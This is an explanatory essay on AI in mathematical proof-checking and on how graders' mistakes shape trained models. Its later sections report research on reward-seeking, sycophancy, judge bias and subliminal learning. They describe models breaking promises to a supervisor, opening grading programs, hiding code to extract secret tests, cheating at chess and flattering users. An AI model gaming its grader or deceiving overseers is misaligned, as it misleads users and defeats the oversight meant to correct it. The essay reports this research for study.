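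The largest project of this kind concerned the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a problem in a published argument for one part of the proof, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The team proved that part another way, so the classification stands.

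### A false theorem about the Higgs field

In these two cases the argument was faulty but the conclusion was right. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) found that a widely cited theorem was false.

The theorem comes from a 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel. It concerns a popular extension of the standard theory of particle physics, with two Higgs fields in place of one. Such a model is stable if its potential energy has a lower limit. We can describe the fields by a direction and a size r, which is zero or more, and the energy is then

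energy = ar + br²

where a and b depend only on the direction. If b is positive, the energy eventually rises as r grows, so it has a lowest point in that direction. If b is zero, it has one as long as a isn't negative. Maniatis and colleagues claimed that the model is stable if every direction meets one of these two conditions.

This sounds right, because the energy then has a floor in every direction. But the floor may get lower and lower as the direction changes. When a is negative, the lowest energy is −a²/(4b), which is enormous if b is small enough. Tooby-Smith gave an example in which this happens. For some of its directions, which we can label by an angle θ, a is −sin θ and b is (1 − cos θ)²:

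| θ | a | b | Lowest energy in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | −1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 10° | −0.17 | 0.00023 | −33 |
| 1° | −0.017 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | −3,283 |
| 0.1° | −0.0017 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² | −328,280 |
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every direction passes the 2006 test, even 0°, where the energy is always zero. Yet the energy has no lower limit, because we can always choose a smaller angle. A physicist who tested directions one by one would only have become more confident in the theorem.

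Tooby-Smith also proved a correct condition. There must be a single number c such that, in every direction, b is not negative and a² is at most 4cb whenever a is negative. In other words, no floor may lie deeper than c. This condition is harder to use than the 2006 one because it requires finding c.

He had picked the paper because he expected it to be correct and easy to formalize, and he says the job was meant to be "a tick-box exercise". He did not use AI extensively, so the credit belongs to a person working with a proof checker. The mistake did little damage because it affects only models on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the br² part of the energy, where the paper's results hold.

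Tooby-Smith believes this is the first serious error found in a physics paper through formalization. The paper was one of the first in physics that anyone tried to formalize, and he worries that there are many more such errors, though one case is not enough to estimate how many.

### Was Aumann's proof broken?

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved a theorem that economists have taught ever since. Suppose two people start with the same beliefs and then receive different information about some event. If their new estimates of its probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means both people know the estimates, each knows the other knows them, and so on without end.

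The main step of the proof is simple arithmetic. Suppose a teacher finds that 30% of the pupils in every class wear glasses. Then 30% of the whole school wears glasses, whatever the class sizes. If a nurse divides the same pupils by year group and finds the same share in every year, that share must also be 30%. In the theorem, the classes and year groups represent the two people's ways of dividing up the possibilities. Common knowledge ensures that each person's estimate is the same in every group that matters.

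*Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a June Fortune article, reported that Axiom Math's system had found a gap in the proof, an assumption that Aumann "stated but never actually proved". In the article, the economist Scott Kominers said the proof relied on more structure than people had realised. The article doesn't identify the assumption. Fortune later changed "broken" in the headline to "unproven".

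Aumann's paper is four pages long and does leave supporting facts unproved. Two of them matter for the argument:

- He says that we can start from one possibility, move to any other that shares a group with it, and repeat, and that this leads to a block which both people divide up completely. In the school, the block is everyone we can reach by moving between classmates and members of the same year. If we can reach one pupil in a class, we can reach the whole class, and the same is true of a year group. So the block consists of whole classes and whole year groups, as he needs.
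- He adds up probabilities over all the groups in the block, and there may be infinitely many. This is legitimate because he assumes that none of the groups has zero probability. At most 10 separate groups can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most 100 can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so we can put them all in a list and add them up.

Each gap in Aumann's proof takes a few lines to fill. Aumann left out background that he expected readers to supply, and the theorem was never in doubt. Lichtenberg overstates the case in writing that nobody had mathematically proved it before Axiom. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* files contain a complete Lean proof of the theorem. The model AxiomProver produced formal proofs, and people cleaned up the final version by hand.

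The computer scientist Scott Aaronson heard a talk about the Lean proof at a workshop. In the comments on *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, he asked what anyone had learned from the proof, since everybody already knew that the theorem requires shared starting beliefs. A reader, Michael Frank Martin, answered that it requires less: the two people can disagree about almost everything, as long as they would give the event the same probability if they knew only what is common knowledge between them. Aumann's argument supports this, because the teacher and the nurse need to agree only on the share for the whole school. The main benefit of the proof was a more exact list of what the theorem assumes.

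### How many papers contain errors?

Formalizing a paper is still a lot of work, so some researchers ask a model to read ordinary proofs and look for mistakes. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, did this for tens of thousands of papers on arXiv, a website where mathematicians post their work:

| Field | Papers | Flagged as wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and overview | 403 | 55 | 13.6% |
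| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 2,347 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 2,271 | 9.6% |
| Category theory | 3,720 | 228 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology | 446 | 16 | 3.6% |

Rivin built the system with the help of GPT-5 and Claude. The system works out its own proof, compares it with the one in the paper, and gives a verdict such as "paper wrong, model correct". Rivin doesn't report how often human experts agreed with the verdicts, so these rates measure how often the system claimed to find an error, which may differ from how often there was one.

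The difference could be large. Suppose the system flags 11.4% of all papers and catches 80% of those that contain errors. If it wrongly flags 5% of the sound papers, about 8.5% of papers contain errors. If it wrongly flags 10% of the sound papers, only 2% of papers contain errors.

The system appears to make mistakes. It flagged seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but in four of them it marked its own answer wrong too. In one, it gives a counterexample built from the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, and describes the gaps between them as unbounded, although they are never larger than 2. Rivin's paper is also inconsistent. It gives the total as over 37,000 papers in one place and over 65,000 in another, while the table adds up to 48,996, and it lists category theory's error rate as both 6.1% and 0%.

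In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of checking on 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 mistakes. A model rewrote each proof as a series of short blocks in ordinary language, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and then checked the blocks one at a time. This caught more of the known mistakes than asking a model to read the whole proof at once, and raised fewer false alarms.

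Barkallah and colleagues also repeated the check several times and rejected a proof if any attempt found a mistake. This catches more errors but raises more false alarms. For example, if one attempt has a 50% chance of detecting an error and a 5% chance of flagging a sound proof, eight independent attempts will detect the error 99.6% of the time but flag 34% of sound proofs. Some of the reported false alarms may be real errors, because they counted every mistake that the authors hadn't disclosed as a false alarm.

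### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof checker raises far fewer false alarms, but it checks only what someone has typed in. Krippendorf and colleagues separate three questions, of which the checker can settle only the first: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement matches what its author meant, and whether its assumptions suit the physical system.

Translating a statement into Lean can easily change its meaning. Lean's basic counting numbers can't be negative, so 3 − 5 equals 0. This makes the usual rule that (a − b) + b equals a false, because (3 − 5) + 5 gives 5 instead of 3. Lean will also accept a proof that a − b is never negative, which is false in ordinary arithmetic.

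Even when the formal statement is faithful, the formal proof can also differ from the written one. OpenAI published a proof, with a version in Lean, that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument, which other mathematicians will read and learn from, is sound.

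Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which limits what a fully automatic translator can guarantee. This is less of a problem for a human reader, who needs to compare only the definitions and the theorem statement with the original because Lean checks the rest.

The checker may also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of code that Lean marked as a valid proof of the theorem, whose genuine formal proof is 13 million lines long. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have fixed it.

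A person is unlikely to find such a bug by accident, but a model that earns rewards for passing the check may find and exploit it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends extra tests for any AI-written Lean code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and by mid-November nobody had systematically run these tests on that code. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. That is mildly encouraging, though three papers chosen at random would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time.

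### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

Models have also overturned things that mathematicians believed but had not proved. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if we place n points on a flat surface. A square grid gives many such pairs if we scale it so that a well-chosen distance between its points becomes one unit. Before scaling, when neighbouring points are 1 apart, each point well inside the grid has 4 others at distance 1, 12 at distance 5, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and 24 at distance √325. Larger grids allow distances at which each point has more partners, but the number of partners grows very slowly.

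Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He thought that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs among n points stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. Most specialists expected him to be right. In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved him wrong by showing that, for some fixed exponent above 1, arrangements of arbitrarily many points have at least n raised to that exponent pairs. No single drawing can show this, so mathematicians had to check a written argument. Lichtenberg reports that the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers was impressed, and that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, predicted similar successes in many other areas.

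The second conjecture was about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and a second, which turns (x, y) into (x − y², y), undoes the first. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks tiny regions around each point. For the first map, it is 1 everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes it.

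Experts had no settled view on whether the Jacobian conjecture was true. Arno van den Essen, a leading authority, titled his 1997 survey *To believe or not to believe*. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample he had found with Anthropic's model Fable 5. It was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*.

A counterexample of this kind is easy to check. We calculate the determinant and confirm that it is constant, then put in two different points and confirm that the map sends them to the same place. The map then has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg plays down the achievement, saying it mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials". That also explains why a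 model could help, since there were too many candidates for people to try but each one was quick to test.

Teachers presented both conjectures as open questions, so neither was an inherited error like the count of 48 chromosomes. But a model trained on what mathematicians had written about Erdős's problem would have picked up their expectation that he was right. The result shows that a model can contradict a belief most of its teachers share, at least when a proof can settle the matter.

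### When the answer key is wrong

AI models sometimes correct the people grading them. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 right. Several of its answers were at first marked wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used an AI system that searches the scientific literature, along with a panel of human experts, to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge. It estimated that 29% of the official answers to these questions conflicted with published evidence. The exam's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions.

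The way they chose the questions probably made this worse. They accepted a question only if leading models had failed it, and models nearly always "fail" a question with a wrong official answer. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong answers, and models get 80% of the others right. Then out of every 100 submissions, the 5 bad questions pass the filter along with only 19 good ones, so 21% of the questions that pass have wrong answers.

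Checking the answer key only when a model disagrees with it creates a bias, much as Millikan did by examining unwelcome viscosity values more closely. If the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, nobody rechecks the answer. Corrections tend to raise the model's score, while the points it gained by matching wrong answers go unnoticed.

People accepted these corrections because they could check the answers without trusting the model. A physicist can redo a calculation, and a chemist can look up an experiment. The false conjectures and faulty proofs can also be checked this way, but Rivin's error rates are hard to use because nobody has checked most of the verdicts. The need for such checks also limits which corrections we hear about. If a model had given the number of human chromosomes as 46 in 1950, it would have been marked wrong, and a panel of experts who searched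 the literature would have agreed with the marking.

### Models that know only old texts

One way to study that situation is to train a model only on texts from before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed such a test, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. The model would know only what people knew in 1911 and would have to come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

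The 1911 cutoff makes the test demanding. Einstein had already published special relativity, but his 1911 prediction of how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight was about half the correct value. A model trained on the physics of that year would therefore inherit Newton's theory from textbooks and a wrong prediction from Einstein.

It would also have evidence against Newton. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In general relativity, the extra turn in each orbit is

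6πGM / (c²A(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, A half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how stretched it is. This comes to about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43. The model could make this check using only numbers available in 1911.

Such models already exist on a small scale. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained a family called Ranke-4B on texts up to various cut-off dates, the earliest being 1913. They built it for historians studying how people thought at the time, so it provides little evidence about whether a model could make a discovery.

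If a model passed Hassabis's test, sceptics would ask whether it had worked out the theory itself. Digitised old books often include modern introductions and notes, and a few stray pages on relativity could reveal the answer. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's leading models are trained on, so the model might be too weak to do physics.

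## What happens when the teacher of a model also grades it?

If a grader marks a correct answer wrong in a test, it only lowers the model's score. The same mistake in training changes the model, because training on ratings makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the grader shares a false belief with the people who wrote the training material, the model learns the error from that material and then gets less reward for answers that contradict it.

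Suppose a grader is wrong about 100 of 1,000 questions and gives a point for every answer it considers right:

| Model | Correct answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right answer | 1,000 | 900 |
| Copies half of the grader's mistakes | 950 | 950 |
| Always gives the answer the grader expects | 900 | 1,000 |

Training depends only on the last column. For each of the grader's mistakes that the model learns to predict, it gains a point but answers one fewer question correctly. The three models behave identically on the other 900 questions, so the grader gives them the same score there.

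A model gains from matching its grader's mistakes only if those mistakes are predictable. If the grader misjudged one yes-or-no answer in ten at random, a right answer would earn the point 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, so the model would still score best by answering correctly.

### How a small bias grows

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the chatbot's answers. The reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when RLHF makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the paper's idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities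 so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 73% of comparisons. The usual formula for turning choices into rewards then gives agreement a reward 1 point higher than correction. If β, which sets how strongly training favors higher rewards, is 2, training multiplies the weight of agreement by e², or 7.4. That raises it from 0.3 to 2.2 while the weight of correction stays at 0.7, so the chatbot now agrees 76% of the time. A chatbot that had agreed only once in 1,000 times would still agree less than 1% of the time after the same training, so a model that already corrects the belief almost every time is much safer from this effect.

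When training is strong, average reward can be a misleading guide to which answers become more common. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers get 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, gets 5. The average reward for agreement is only 0.5, and weak training makes it slightly rarer. But with stronger training, at β = 1, the charming answers get so much weight that agreement rises from 30% to 71%.

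### Telling people what they want to hear

AI researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether human raters really reward it. They used an AI grader to measure how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human ratings:

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
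|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters have a weak preference for agreement, and some of it is justified, because a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. When users made false claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, but Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So the bias depends on the raters and what they are asked to judge.

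But even a weak preference can matter after training. In HH-RLHF, excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. If they did the same when the user was wrong, the training in the first example above would raise agreement from 30% to 47%.

AI judges can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make a judge favour flattery. They then trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Values picked at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it, so the experiment shows that well-meant instructions can cause sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

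They found a larger effect outside training, where putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. Their AI grader disagreed with human judgements on about 8% of test cases, more than either effect. But the same grader scored both sides of each comparison, so its mistakes should largely cancel unless it made more of them on one side.

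Users may not notice the flattery, or may not mind it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. According to Stanford (2026), they also became more certain they were right, yet still preferred the agreeable model. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that this creates "perverse incentives", since a company that trains on its users' ratings would reward the behaviour that harms them.

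### Learning the grader instead of the task

A model could also learn a more general rule, which is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what they intend. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict:

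1. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and style guides, in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of computer code and users prefer another. The styles were harmless alternatives, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated the grader gap:

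grader gap = share of programs in a style when the grader prefers it − share when the users prefer it

If 80% of the first copy's programs use single quotation marks, compared with 30% of the second copy's, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to describe the grader and someone else as having conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might predict that users share them.

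Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's model o3. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, models from later stages sided more with the grader, whether the documents put it in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gaps changed much less, so the later models hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents. But the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

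They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test might have made the late model look like an improvement.

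To check the method, the researchers trained other models, each to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, though the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Learning to cheat had raised the grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

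The o3 versions had no safety training, so we can't infer from these results how the released model behaves. The promise task also resembled situations described in the fake documents, which may have made the effect unusually strong. But the results are good evidence that training on rewards can make a model more sensitive to what it predicts the grader will favor.

When a model has learned the wrong rule, developers can often correct it by adding examples where the rule fails. That may not work when the teacher is also the grader, because the grader decides what counts as failure. A model that correctly predicts the grader's judgments gets full marks on every new example, even when those judgments are wrong.

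### Judges that share the candidate's mistakes

AI judges tend to favour models similar to themselves, much as tenure committees tend to favour candidates who share their beliefs, which is known as homophily. Goel and colleagues, who measured how similar models are to their teachers, also had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without giving the judges an answer key. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

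All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, where 1 is perfect. This was partly because accurate models resemble one another, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They didn't vary similarity to see whether scores changed, so they can't be sure that it caused the higher scores.

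Simple arithmetic shows why it probably was. Suppose a judge gets 20% of four-choice questions wrong and accepts any answer that matches its own:

| Candidate | True score | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 80% |
| Makes exactly the judge's mistakes | 80% | 100% |
| As accurate as the judge, with unrelated mistakes | 80% | 65% |

The judge needs no preference for its own kind to produce these scores. It only has to believe its own answers.

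Real models fall between the last two rows. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on the public Helm leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models.

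These comparisons probably exaggerate how similar the models are, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. And if the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right one count as sharing an error. But a judge accepts a mistake it shares, whatever the cause. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A judge can't reward a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself, so it becomes less useful as the models it grades become more accurate than it is.

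As with tenure committees, an error can affect who judges later candidates. If developers use a model that did well with one judge to grade the next model, they may pass on the mistakes that helped it succeed. But candidates in the tenure model keep their theory for life, whereas training moves an AI model towards the answers its grader rewards. A candidate with the better theory may also happen to get a friendly evaluator, while an AI model may have the same judge every time. On the other hand, developers can test a judge on questions with known answers and replace it at once, whereas tenured evaluators may stay until they retire.

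### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also influence a student through material that seems to have nothing to do with the trait it passes on. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. Instruct a model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. This is the teacher.
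2. Throw out any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. This is the student.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A student model sometimes picks up its teacher's preference for cats. Developers can make the teacher and student from the same starting version, called a base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, a preference for owls passed to students with the same base model as the teacher, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

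A small example shows why the base model matters. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, u and v, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is u, and its answer to a number question is u + v. Giving the teacher a preference for owls raises its u to 1, so its answer to the number question also becomes 1. Training a student that also starts with u and v at 0 to give this answer raises both equally, to 0.5 each. The student's preference for owls is now 0.5, even though it was trained only on the number question. If the student were a different model, whose preference for owls was u − v, the same training would leave that preference at 0.

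Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary but makes a large difference. They compared small models that had started from the same or different random numbers, and had read the same text in the same or a different order. For each student, they checked whether its preference for the teacher's animal had become stronger than that of every student in a control group:

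| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical increase among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting numbers, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting numbers, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the standard instruction used in its training, but in only 13% without it. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after retraining a whole model, though a much smaller one.

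More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%. In another experiment, they made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game. A student trained on that teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11%. The chess student also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words or numbers, which gave it more information than the lists alone.

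Tang and colleagues also tested a teacher that only graded. The student wrote all the text itself, and the teacher supplied its own probabilities for each next word. They screened out text that mentioned the teacher's favourite animal, but the student still came to prefer that animal. When they also left animal names out of the teacher's probabilities, the effect became much weaker but didn't vanish.

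These experiments passed on preferences, skills and habits, not false facts such as a count of 48 chromosomes. They still show that deleting a teacher's visible mistakes may not remove its influence. Scrambling the data isn't reliable either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in earlier work. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies, one family of models kept 40% to 92% of the effect.

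Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's is a simpler precaution. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight new kinds of training data and describes a way to detect and prevent it without making the student worse at its task.

### Can developers build a better grader?

Using several judges helps only where their mistakes differ. When two models on the Helm leaderboard both miss a question, they give different answers only 40% of the time, so comparing their answers would usually fail to reveal a problem. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will differ. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions they both missed.

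Developers can also correct a known bias in the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty for agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the first example above, agreement earned 1 point more than correction, so a penalty of 1 point would keep the chatbot at its original 30%. The penalty wouldn't remove existing sycophancy, and applying it requires knowing which of the users' beliefs are false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest correcting the ratings instead, by recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the examples, but they didn't test whether this works.

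A grader with tools can check an answer it couldn't have worked out itself, for instance by running a program. Checks by an outside tool have already helped overturn wrong answers that a model gave in most of its attempts at a question. But a tool that only searches the literature won't expose an error that most papers repeat.

For some tasks, developers can reward a checkable outcome, such as a program that passes its tests, instead of relying on the grader's opinion. The model is then rewarded for passing the check, which may not be the same as doing the job. Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 versions looked for or opened the grading program in up to a third of attempts on some tests. They also cite an evaluation by the research organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to extract information about secret tests.

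A model's improvement after training doesn't prove that its grader's rewards were accurate. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines models that improved even when their rewards were random. Two versions of one model also responded differently to identical attempts and rewards, so the outcome depended partly on what the model was like beforehand. To find out whether a grader is teaching anything, developers would need to train the same model with random rewards for comparison.

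Kim and colleagues recommend testing each judge against known answers, separately for each model it grades, since a judge may score one model accurately and another far too high. Testing whether a model is reward-seeking is harder, because the model may recognise the test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model had to choose between what users wanted and what the grader wanted. It reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.
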